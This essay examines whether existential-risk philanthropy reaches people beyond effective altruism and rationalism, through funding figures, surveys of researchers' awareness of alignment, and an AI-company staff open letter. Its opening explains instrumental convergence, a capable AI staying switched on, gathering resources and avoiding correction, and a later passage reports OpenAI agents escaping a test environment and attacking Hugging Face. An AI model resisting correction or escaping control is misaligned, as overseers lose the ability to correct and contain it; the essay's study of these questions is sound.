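# Does existential-risk philanthropy reach people outside the effective altruism and rationalist communities?

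## The claim and the communities it concerns

Existential-risk philanthropy is giving meant to reduce the chance that humanity dies out or suffers a collapse from which it never recovers. Its donors support work on the risks from AI, nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, now gives far more to AI than to the other two. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports 2025 funding of $351 million for AI and $65 million for biosecurity.

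The AI money goes to AI safety, the field concerned with preventing harm from AI. Many computer scientists use that phrase for robustness (whether a system keeps working on strange or hostile inputs) or for fairness, and have no particular view about extinction. AI alignment is a narrower term for the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, and for the research field that works on it. The argument linking alignment to extinction is that a very capable system with a goal slightly different from the intended one would have reason to stay switched on, gather resources and avoid correction, because doing so helps achieve almost any goal. Philosophers call this thesis instrumental convergence. If the system also outmatched its operators, they might not be able to stop it.

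Two overlapping communities supplied much of the field's early talent and money. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good per dollar or hour. It began with causes such as malaria nets and deworming and later added AI. Effective altruists are a small part of global health work but dominate AI safety, partly because they took up the problem so early, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. The rationalist community grew around LessWrong, an online forum, and the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. Many prominent safety researchers credit his essays and his Harry Potter fan fiction with drawing them in. The field also has roots in universities. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote about the dangers of a single-minded AI in 2003, and the computer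 scientist Stuart Russell founded an alignment centre at Berkeley in 2016.

### Who pays, and for what

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, draws mainly on the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It told its newsletter readers that the new name better suited a funder working with many donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Existential risk is only part of its work. It directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, according to *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026), and has promised global health charities $4.5 billion over three years, according to *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026).

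Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training new people in 2024, doubled that in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. The largest single AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, will get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, will get $68 million over three.

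The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets Coefficient beside the other funders. Its 2026 figures are expectations, many of the numbers are its author's best guesses from public information, and some money appears in more than one row. These are the largest:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Source of the money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1bn | Mainly Tuna and Moskovitz |
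| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m | Mostly donors whom it advises |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m | Jaan Tallinn |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | A Swiss non-profit that also invests |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250m | Its stake in OpenAI |

Including the smaller funders, the 2025 column totals roughly $550 million, about 70 percent of it from Coefficient. Coefficient's share would fall to a little over half based on the expected figures for 2026. Some funders in the table are not strictly existential-risk donors. Schmidt Sciences also funds work to make AI more capable, and the OpenAI Foundation's concerns include AI's effects on young people.

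Totals for Coefficient's giving depend on which grants are counted. Soon after Coefficient changed its name, Transformer reported that it had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups "navigating transformative AI". Coefficient's own figures for 2024 and 2025 total $519 million. The lower figure probably covers a narrower category and only grants that were public at the time. The bulletin's author could not establish how much Coefficient gives in unpublished grants.

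The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million in recommended grants. Some of these are for organizations within the effective altruism and rationalist communities, including $1.3 million for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, and $1.6 million for MIRI, most of it as a pledge to match other donations. Two of the nine evaluators who agreed to be named, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI, although nearly all of MIRI's award came from a panel on which neither sat. Other recommended grants support work directed at people outside these communities, including $2.0 million for the AI Futures Project, which writes forecasts of how AI might develop, $1.6 million for the AI Policy Institute, which polls American voters, and $783,000 for the Tarbell Center for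 AI Journalism.

Tarbell pays the salaries of fellows who work in ordinary newsrooms. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* describes a fellow at NBC News who covered accusations that OpenAI was using legal tactics against its critics, including one of Tarbell's donors. NBC disclosed the connection, and Tarbell says that neither it nor its donors control what fellows write. People who read that story saw work funded by existential-risk philanthropy, very likely without having heard of effective altruism. Research funded by a grant for alignment theory, however, may be intended for only a few hundred readers, and it would be odd to call that grant a failure because the public never saw the work.

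Much more money may be on the way. When the AI company Anthropic listed its shares, its seven co-founders said they would give away 80 percent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Nobody knows how much of this money will go to AI safety, and charities for global health and animal welfare also hope for a share. One percent of it would roughly equal what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

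### The claim as its critics state it

"The AI safety field is mostly talking to itself," Celia Ford wrote in April 2026 in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* ("normies" are people outside the subculture). She argued that the insularity was deliberate. For years researchers, executives and the policymakers they knew talked in private, partly because they feared that publicity would set off a race to build the systems that worried them. She conceded that the fear had some basis, since Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* helped to inspire the founding of OpenAI. But as a result, she wrote, the public has no idea who these people are. Akshyae Singh, who co-founded a training programme for makers of AI safety videos, said the usual response outside San Francisco and Washington is "Who are you guys?" In Ford's account, populist anger at AI companies is filling that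 gap.

Ford's evidence is mostly observation and interviews. A protest against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026 drew somewhere between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. Women are scarce in the field, especially in technical jobs. Organisers and advocates told her that the field does not know how to talk to ordinary people. She offered no figures for who reads or watches the funded material, and some of her own examples suggest a wider reach. *Superintelligence* was on the *New York Times* best-seller list. John Sherman, a television and video producer in Baltimore who by his own account knew nothing about AI, came across an article by Yudkowsky in *Time* in 2023 and now runs a non-profit that warns the public about extinction. His case shows that people outside the field can be reached this way, but not how often that happens.

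Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, and Ford disagree on a separate question, whether the field should seek a mass audience at all.

Transformer, which published Ford's piece, has ties to effective altruism. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* discloses that it is a project of the Tarbell Center and that Coefficient Giving is its primary funder, though it claims editorial independence. Transformer also states that its editor, Shakeel Hashim, used to run communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism. These ties make the charge harder to dismiss as an outsider's hostility. But Transformer also has an interest in the charge, because it exists to explain AI to decision makers and has something to gain if donors conclude that the field explains itself badly.

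### The seventeen interviews

Ford relied on one piece of research, *Big Picture AI Safety*, for which McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. McLean asked, among other things, whether the AI safety community had made any big mistakes. The respondents included Ajeya Cotra, Richard Ngo, Evan Hubinger, the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield, and Adam Gleave, founder of FAR.AI, the research non-profit that published the results. FAR.AI's main supporters include Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026).

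Eight of the 17 called the field too insular. Only the complaint about too much abstract argument, with nine, came up more often. Eight out of 17 sounds like strong support for Ford, until one looks at what the eight meant:

- Two said that the field had brushed aside AI ethics, the study of present harms such as discrimination.
- Two wanted more contact with universities, since much of the research appears only on LessWrong and its sister forum.
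- Two thought that people trained in mathematics and computing undervalue other disciplines; Hadfield's example was that they treat human values as a fixed list, where social scientists see the shifting product of people's dealings with one another.
- Two objected to jargon such as "p(doom)", a person's estimated probability of catastrophe, because it puts newcomers off.

Under the same heading, Cotra criticised the secrecy of some research groups, and Holly Elmore, an activist for a pause in AI development, suspected that the rationalists had deliberately kept others out. Most of these criticisms concern whom the field listens to, and only the objection to jargon is clearly about how outsiders receive what the field says. Two other themes are closer to Ford's point. Six respondents thought that AI safety could communicate better with the wider world, and three thought that it had underrated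 public support and government as routes to safety.

McLean acknowledged the limits of the exercise. He chose people for their variety of opinion and background, their seniority, and how easy they were to reach. Several respondents criticised MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available. Everyone he asked already gave some credence to existential risk from AI. Because he did not raise every theme with every person, it is unclear whether the nine who did not mention insularity disagreed with the eight who did.

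Even a perfect sample of insiders could not settle the matter, though. Insiders can report their own behavior, such as publishing on a forum, hiring their friends or neglecting sociology. But they cannot see the reader in Ohio who bought *Superintelligence*, was or was not persuaded, and never wrote to anyone about it. The outsiders they meet are mostly people who sought them out. Learning about the wider audience requires asking its members directly or counting them.

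### Three claims and four senses of reach

The phrase "talking to itself" combines three claims: that few outsiders encounter the material, that few outsiders accept it, and that the people who produce it are alike. Outsiders here are people who take no part in effective altruism or the rationalist community, so a machine-learning professor, a product manager at an AI company, a Senate aide and a retired teacher can all qualify.

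Any one of the three claims can be true while another is false. A very uniform group can write a bestseller, and a message that reaches everybody may still not convince anyone. Data on who works in the field are direct evidence about how alike its members are, but only weak evidence about the other two claims. People with similar backgrounds may still disagree, so likeness of background and likeness of opinion need to be considered separately. Seven of McLean's respondents found the standard story of an AI takeover at least partly convincing, two explicitly rejected it, and he came away thinking the field was more divided than an outsider might guess.

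Reach itself can mean at least four things, and a finding about one of them often says nothing about the next.

Exposure means having come across the material, as measured by views, visits or copies sold. Large audiences made up mostly of people with no tie to either community would count against Ford's claim. A large number alone would not, because ten thousand views could come from a thousand LessWrong readers viewing the material ten times each.

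Awareness means being able to say that one has heard of an idea. To test it, researchers need a sample drawn without regard to interest in the subject, because people who care about AI risk are more likely to answer questions about it. If a large share of such a sample recognised the term "alignment", or the idea that AI might cause human extinction, it would be hard to maintain that discussion of these ideas is confined to the effective altruism and rationalist communities. However, many people who recognise a term could not explain it.

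Agreement means accepting the argument or sharing the concern. The claim would be weakened here if a representative sample of outsiders endorsed the concern, or if outsiders who read or watched the material in a controlled experiment became more concerned and remained so. Agreement in a poll does not by itself show that the philanthropy worked, because people feared hostile machines long before any foundation funded work on the subject. Alex McCoy, a political organiser, told Transformer that voters who worry about jobs may well also believe in Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Donors would like to know their counterfactual reach, the number of people who encountered the idea only because of the funded work, but a poll cannot measure this.

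Action means doing something because of the material, such as changing jobs, signing a statement, voting or drafting a law. Outsiders who did so, and who could point to funded work as the reason, would count against the claim even if there were few of them, since one committee chair can matter more than a million viewers. Some of them are easy to miss, because an outsider who acts by joining the field stops being an outsider. Sherman is now one of the field's own advocates, and a census of AI safety taken today would list him as an insider. A field could recruit outsiders every year and still look closed in every census, so the useful evidence is where its people were before they joined.

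## What machine-learning researchers have heard of alignment

Machine-learning researchers ought to be the easiest outsiders for AI safety to reach, because they share conferences, employers and a lot of mathematics with alignment researchers. The direct evidence on whether they know the field's vocabulary comes from two studies of about a hundred people each. Much larger surveys measure what researchers fear from AI, but people often quote the results as if they showed which ideas researchers had heard of.

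### The interviews of 2022

Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, about nine months before ChatGPT was released. Gates found 92 of them through papers submitted in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and the other five through recommendations. Sixty-eight percent were academics and 22 percent worked in industry; the rest did both or belonged to research institutes. Thirty-eight were PhD students, the biggest group.

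Gates put two arguments to nearly all the interviewees, using the example of an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting people. The alignment argument was that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The other argument, a version of instrumental convergence, was that such systems would have an incentive to keep people from shutting them off. Seventy-six percent of the interviewees said they had heard of AI safety, but only 41 percent had heard of AI alignment.

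The 41 percent is a rough figure because it rests on 96 people. The usual 95 percent margin of error for a proportion p in a random sample of n people is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Here that is 1.96 × √(0.41 × 0.59/96), or just under 10 points, so the true share among researchers of this kind could easily be anywhere from 31 to 51 percent. This margin accounts only for chance in sampling, not for any differences between researchers who agreed to a long conversation about the future of AI and those who would have declined.

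The 76 percent is harder to interpret, since some of these people may have known "AI safety" only in its robustness or fairness sense.

Computer-vision researchers were the least likely to have heard of AI safety. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains systems by rewarding them, were more likely to know both terms, perhaps because their systems often collect rewards in unintended ways. Senior researchers were more likely than junior ones to know of alignment. Only 21 interviewees worked solely in companies, too few to support firm conclusions about industry. The margin of error for a group that size is about 21 points when the true share is near half. Among 27 people with a recorded company size, those at larger companies were somewhat less likely to know the term, but a correlation that weak (−0.24) could easily be chance in so small a group.

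### Agreement without the vocabulary

Of the about 57 interviewees who had never heard of AI alignment, 30 (53 percent) thought the argument for it was valid when Gates presented it to them. They made up more than half of the 55 people who accepted the argument. Roughly 64 percent of the interviewees who knew the term accepted the argument, but the groups are small enough that the difference could well be due to chance.

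These thirty people agreed with the argument but were unfamiliar with alignment. Anyone who has trained models has probably watched one exploit a flaw in its objective, so the claim that a system may not do what its designers meant is familiar even to someone who has never seen the word "alignment". Their answers count against the idea that the argument persuades only people who read a lot of LessWrong. But they also show how little of the field's own writing had reached ordinary researchers by 2022, at least under the name the field uses.

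The figure of 55 is generous, though, because Gates's team counted anyone who called the argument valid at any point in the conversation. Fifty-eight people called it invalid at some point, and since only 95 gave any response, at least 18 said both. The team also admitted that its coding of the transcripts was somewhat haphazard. One person did most of it, and nobody checked all of it. People may also concede more out of politeness to an interviewer who plainly cares about the subject than they would on paper.

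### Field's survey and the 21 percent

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) used a written survey to ask about familiarity with alignment. Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 replies (about 10 percent). Most people on the list had written papers for NeurIPS. Field added about 100 PhD students, roughly 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the ERA:AI fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey. Two thirds of those who replied were academics, eighteen worked in industry, and ten were AI safety researchers, mostly from the ERA:AI fellowship.

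Respondents rated how well they knew eight terms on a five-point scale: "Never heard of it", "Heard of it", "Know a little", "Know a fair amount" and "Know it well". Four of the terms came from ordinary machine learning and four from alignment. Besides the alignment problem and instrumental convergence, the alignment terms were scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors) and coherent extrapolated volition (the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed). Field reports the two lowest answers together and the two highest together, so the share who knew "a little" follows by subtraction:

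| Term | Never or only heard of it | Know a little | Know a fair amount or well | Academics who had never or only heard of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The AI alignment problem | 33% | 20% | 47% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 19% | 23% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 16% | 21% | 70% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 15% | 8% | 80% |

In the abstract, Field writes that only 21 percent of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence, and he makes nearly the same claim in the discussion. But the table shows that at least 37 percent had heard of it, since 63 percent had either never heard of the term or only heard of it, and the rest knew at least a little about it. Some of the 63 percent had heard of it too, so the true share may have been much higher, but it can't be calculated because Field merged "Never heard of it" with "Heard of it". The 21 percent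 is the share who knew the term "well" or "fairly well", which is how Field describes it in the results. He makes the same mistake in the discussion about coherent extrapolated volition, where he treats the 8 percent who knew it fairly well as the only ones who had heard of it.

So the abstract makes AI safety's central argument look more obscure than it was among these people. But the sample probably overstates how well machine-learning researchers in general know it. Field's consent form announced a survey about familiarity with AI safety concepts, which gave people who already knew some of them more reason to continue. The ten safety researchers probably also raise the overall figure. About 23 of the 111 respondents knew instrumental convergence at least fairly well. If all ten were among them, as seems likely, that leaves about 13 of the other 101, or 13 percent.

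There is again hardly any evidence about industry. The table has no industry column, but the other figures allow a rough estimate for the alignment problem. Of the 111 people surveyed, 33 percent, or 37 people, knew little or nothing of the problem. Among the 73 academics it was 30 percent, or 22 people, which leaves 15 in the remaining groups. If none of those 15 were safety researchers, they made up more than half of the roughly 27 people in industry or in jobs that Field classed as "other". The alignment problem may have been less familiar in companies than in universities, but only 18 of the people surveyed were in industry. For a group that size, the margin of error at 50 percent is 1.96 × √(0.25/18), or 23 points either way, so a survey figure of one half would be compatible with a true figure anywhere from about a quarter to about three quarters.

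Respondents knew the alignment problem better than two standard machine-learning terms. Thirty-three percent had never heard of it or had only heard of it, compared with 43 percent for empirical risk minimisation and 41 percent for Markov random fields, a standard way of representing dependencies among many variables. Both are topics in university machine-learning courses. But a survey that tests for jargon will miss people who know an idea without knowing its name. Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the model that makes the smallest average error on its training data, and plenty of engineers do this daily without knowing the term. Something similar seems to hold for instrumental convergence. Most respondents did not know the term, yet 51 percent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI systems.

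Field also concludes that some scepticism about AI risk may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. The evidence is that respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated. However, the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers, and the correlation for familiarity with the alignment problem was only −0.10. Causation could also run the other way, since people who worry about catastrophe are likely to read about it. The safety researchers, who knew the most and worried the most, would have produced some correlation by themselves. When Field gave respondents short passages on AI risk to read, their views hardly changed.

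### Why the two studies do not make a trend

In 2022, 41 percent of Gates's interviewees had heard of alignment. In Field's survey, 67 percent of respondents met a stricter test, knowing at least a little about the alignment problem. With margins of error, the ranges are about 31 to 51 percent for Gates and 58 to 76 percent for Field, so they do not overlap. The gap could mean that awareness rose sharply after ChatGPT.

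Awareness probably did rise, but we can't tell by how much from these two figures, because the studies differed in nearly everything besides their dates. Gates asked people aloud and then judged from their replies whether they knew the term. Field's respondents ticked a box by themselves and could easily claim to "know a little". All eight terms on Field's list were real, so the survey could not identify people who claim to recognise any technical phrase. Field also recruited safety researchers on purpose, but this explains little of the gap, since the academics alone scored about as well on the alignment problem as the whole sample did. The margins of error do not account for changes in the question or in who was willing to answer.

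Measuring a trend requires asking the same kind of people the same question more than once. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has come closest with a series of surveys that repeats nearly identical questions. But the best-known question is about how likely researchers think a catastrophe is, which they can answer without having heard of alignment.

### What researchers say worries them most

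The largest survey of AI researchers is often taken as a verdict on AI safety. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London emailed 99,516 people with AI papers on a preprint archive in June and July 2024. They report a response rate of 7.6 percent, which matches the number of people who started the survey, but the 4,260 responses they analysed came from 4.3 percent of those invited. About 77 percent of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

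Survey respondents answered an open question about the one thing that most worried them about AI. The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. About 126 people, or 3.4 percent, mentioned existential risk. Malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and the impact on jobs (7.1 percent) each came up at least twice as often. O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to AI safety's interest in long-term, speculative risks, and as a sign that researchers regard AI as a "normal" technology whose dangers lie mostly in how people use it.

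The 3.4 percent figure depends on how the team defined its categories. It counted "alignment and control" separately, at 4.0 percent, and had further categories for advanced AI (2.0 percent), unspecified fears about safety (1.6 percent) and human disempowerment (1.0 percent). One answer in the disempowerment category predicted that humans would lose power as AI systems became more capable and general, a worry most alignment researchers would recognise as their own. The five categories total 12 percent, or less if some answers were counted in more than one. Some of the answers surely had nothing to do with extinction. Still, the share whose main worry concerned AI safety, broadly defined, may have been two or three times 3.4 percent.

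Even 12 percent is a minority, and the result looks solid as a finding about priorities, but it is weak evidence about awareness. The question allowed only one answer, and people can know about a risk and take it seriously while ranking another higher. In Gates's interviews, seventeen people who had just discussed the alignment argument brought up misuse of AI as the bigger problem. The London survey would have counted them under misuse, with no sign that they had ever discussed alignment.

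Catastrophic risks rank much higher when experts rate a list of risks than when they write in their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had 272 experts rate 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. Assuming business as usual, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years above one in ten for 18 of the 24. The two studies don't contradict each other, because these experts were a different group and a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, which is far short of extinction. A list also reminds people of dangers they would not have thought to write down and encourages them to take each one seriously.

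### Asking for a probability

AI Impacts takes the most direct approach, asking researchers for the probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Katja Grace has led four rounds of the survey, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, a survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The median answer to the general form of the question was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent.

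AI Impacts collected its latest answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. It invited 19,874 researchers, received 2,052 responses, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio. The median rose to 10 percent and the mean to 18.3 percent.

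The median doubled in a year, but the mean barely moved. People asked for a probability favor round numbers, so a median can stay at 5 for years and then jump to 10 when a few respondents in every hundred change their minds. In the 2024 round, 51 percent of respondents across all versions of the question answered 10 or more, so the median only just reached 10. One version of the question had already produced a median of 10 in the 2023 round. The response rate also fell, from 15 percent to 10 percent. The higher median may reflect growing concern, but it is weak evidence of it.

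Critics object to the survey's framing as well as its funding. Coefficient Giving and Effective Altruism Funds have both helped to pay for AI Impacts. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them were written from the point of view of an "AI-doomer", and that some required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying a mechanism. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. O'Donovan and colleagues add that asking for a probability hides the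 uncertainty and variety of researchers' opinions and leaves no room for people who would frame the risks differently.

Grace has answered most of this in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so few people could have signed up to express a fear of extinction. AI Impacts paid respondents, typically about $50, to give people with no interest in the subject a reason to reply. In 2023, 95 percent of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few could have quit in disgust when extinction came up. As for funders, she says money for this kind of work has been easy to find, and it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing bias only to introduce bias for a donor's sake.

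These replies are a good answer to the suspicion that the survey attracted mainly worried people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard, asked a slightly reworded version of the question before a public event on AI risk, gave a median answer between 40 and 60 percent. The event took place more than two years after the survey, but its audience shows roughly what extreme self-selection looks like, and the AI Impacts results are far lower.

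Grace's replies are weaker on people like Dietterich, who don't take part because they dislike the questions. She thinks there are few of them, partly because of a tiny follow-up of non-respondents in 2024, in which two of the 12 who replied gave reasons to do with the likely consequences of such research. Nine in ten invitations went unanswered, so the results depend heavily on whether non-respondents resemble respondents, and the survey alone cannot rule out a large difference. The 51 percent who answered 10 or more in 2024 were about 760 people, fewer than 4 percent of everyone invited, though it would be absurd to assume that all the non-respondents would have answered lower.

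Grace concedes that the question's wording, "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", covers a wide range of disasters, and that many respondents probably had something other than literal extinction in mind. Headlines about a 5 percent chance of human extinction therefore overstate what respondents said. She also discusses an experiment in which people gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower after they saw examples of rare events and had to answer in the form "1 in X". She replies that researchers have observed this only once, and that a person who means a tiny chance would more naturally type 0 or 1 than 5. Her reply is reasonable, but the exact medians still seem imprecise, and AI Impacts itself describes them as rough estimates.

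In 2023 AI Impacts asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. This question is less famous than others in the survey, but it is the most informative about reach. Only 10.3 percent chose "a great deal", which AI Impacts described as having a particular interest in the subject. That figure is a rough upper limit on the share of respondents who belonged to the AI safety community. Among people who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", meaning it had come up in a few conversations at most, the median estimate of the probability of extinction or something comparable was 5 percent, the same as among all respondents.

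Grace correctly uses this to show that people already worried about the risk did not produce the result. It also limits how much credit donors can claim for the concern in these surveys. If researchers who have hardly considered the matter give the same median as the whole group, a good part of that concern does not come from reading the field's literature. Perhaps the idea is plausible at first hearing, as it was for Gates's thirty interviewees. Or perhaps 5 percent is the number people give when a stranger asks about something alarming and they do not want to rule it out.

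### Knowing the argument and rejecting it

Some researchers know the argument well and are not persuaded. Roughly 14 of the 39 or so interviewees who had heard of alignment in 2022 did not accept Gates's version of it. Dietterich and van Erven also count here as reached but not persuaded, because they had read the questions closely enough to object to their assumptions. The unworried respondents in a survey include both such people and others who have never come across the argument, and only a question about awareness can separate the two groups. In the London survey, 10 percent of people who did not believe that artificial general intelligence is inevitable named hype as their chief worry, compared with 2 percent of believers. Those who named it had probably heard some hype.

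The surveys themselves also expose researchers to the subject. In each of its last two rounds, AI Impacts asked more than 2,000 AI researchers a question about human extinction, partly with money from existential-risk donors. Most of those researchers had no special interest in the subject. Gates explained the alignment argument to more than 50 people who had never heard the term. Both groups are small relative to the profession, but they consist mostly of outsiders.

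All the surveys of researchers' awareness predate the events of 2026. In July, AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped from a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face, and in September the head of Anthropic called for slower development, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Researchers who had not heard of alignment in 2022 have had many more opportunities since. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that nearly four in ten of the 103 AI researchers in an October 2026 Cybernews poll wanted the most advanced systems developed more slowly, but this result doesn't show how many of them could say what alignment means.

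## What is known about staff and leaders of AI companies

Nobody has published a survey of AI company employees on whether they have heard of alignment. The answer has to come from indirect evidence, and it depends on the employees' roles. The founders and executives of the leading companies know the idea, and many have discussed it in public. Safety staff work on it. Most other researchers at these companies have very probably heard of it too, because some of their colleagues have "alignment" in their job titles. There is almost no evidence about staff in sales, recruiting and infrastructure.

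### Founders and executives

Two of OpenAI's founders have publicly named writers who shaped their thinking. Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014, adding that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and co-founded OpenAI the next year. Sam Altman, now its chief executive, wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most tasks about as well as a person. Altman was partly teasing Yudkowsky, who strongly opposed speeding up AGI. But he also wrote that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind raise money when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

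Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, makes a much broader claim. In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a fundraising appeal from late 2024, its head wrote that ideas from LessWrong had clearly and heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies, which he listed as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, DeepMind and xAI. He was trying to raise $3 million, so he had a strong incentive to make the forum look important. But he also told readers that his wider social circle had probably done about as much harm as good, which is an unusual admission in a fundraising appeal and suggests he wasn't simply promoting the charity.

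His grounds, which he gives in a footnote, are much better for some companies than for others:

- **DeepMind:** Shane Legg, a co-founder, posted on LessWrong in its early days and credits Yudkowsky for his work on AGI. Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, has often referred to ideas from the forum. He also spoke at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and at the Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI with close ties to Yudkowsky's institute.
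- **OpenAI:** The founding team and early employees were steeped in these ideas, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, attended a rationality workshop in 2015.
- **Anthropic:** A substantial fraction of the leadership reads or writes on LessWrong. The footnote has no names.
- **xAI:** Musk, its founder, has read some LessWrong and was strongly influenced by *Superintelligence*, which in turn owed a lot to LessWrong.

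The footnote has nothing about Meta, presumably the exception.

Altman's post supports the claim for OpenAI and, more loosely, for DeepMind. The claim about Anthropic is plausible but unsupported. The claim about xAI seems stretched because it treats Musk's reading of Bostrom as influence from LessWrong, and Bostrom's warnings date from 2003, several years before LessWrong existed. "Heavily influenced" is also a loose standard if attending one workshop counts toward it.

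Even where the claim is true, it is hard to use as evidence of reach beyond the two communities. Musk was an outsider who read a bestseller, but Legg was posting on LessWrong and so was arguably already an insider. Most of the influence on these founders also dates from 2015 or earlier, when existential-risk philanthropy was a small fraction of its present size, so we can learn little from it about what today's grants achieve. And if Yudkowsky's warnings helped lead to the creation of OpenAI, they reached the founders and prompted them to act, but not in the way he hoped.

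### "Pacing the Frontier"

The best evidence about ordinary employees is *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026 in which staff of the leading AI companies warned that AI's capabilities might soon run ahead of "our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They did not ask for a slowdown now. The non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped to organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

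The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, recorded 1,324 on 2 August, and the count later reached 1,386. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the first day's list on the code-sharing site GitHub, includes 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nearly a quarter of the signatories on that list, 267, withheld their names.

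Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the statement about losing control of AI, as did several of his co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. The signatories also include a recruiter and a public-sector account executive at Anthropic, a network engineer and a content producer at Meta, and a Google Cloud security officer who serves media companies. So at least some people in sales and support roles had heard enough about the issue to sign.

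Andrew Trask, a machine-learning researcher, divided the number of signatories on the evening of 28 July by each company's headcount on LinkedIn. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz published the result in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*:

| Employer | Signatories | Headcount on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
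| Google (headcount for DeepMind) | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

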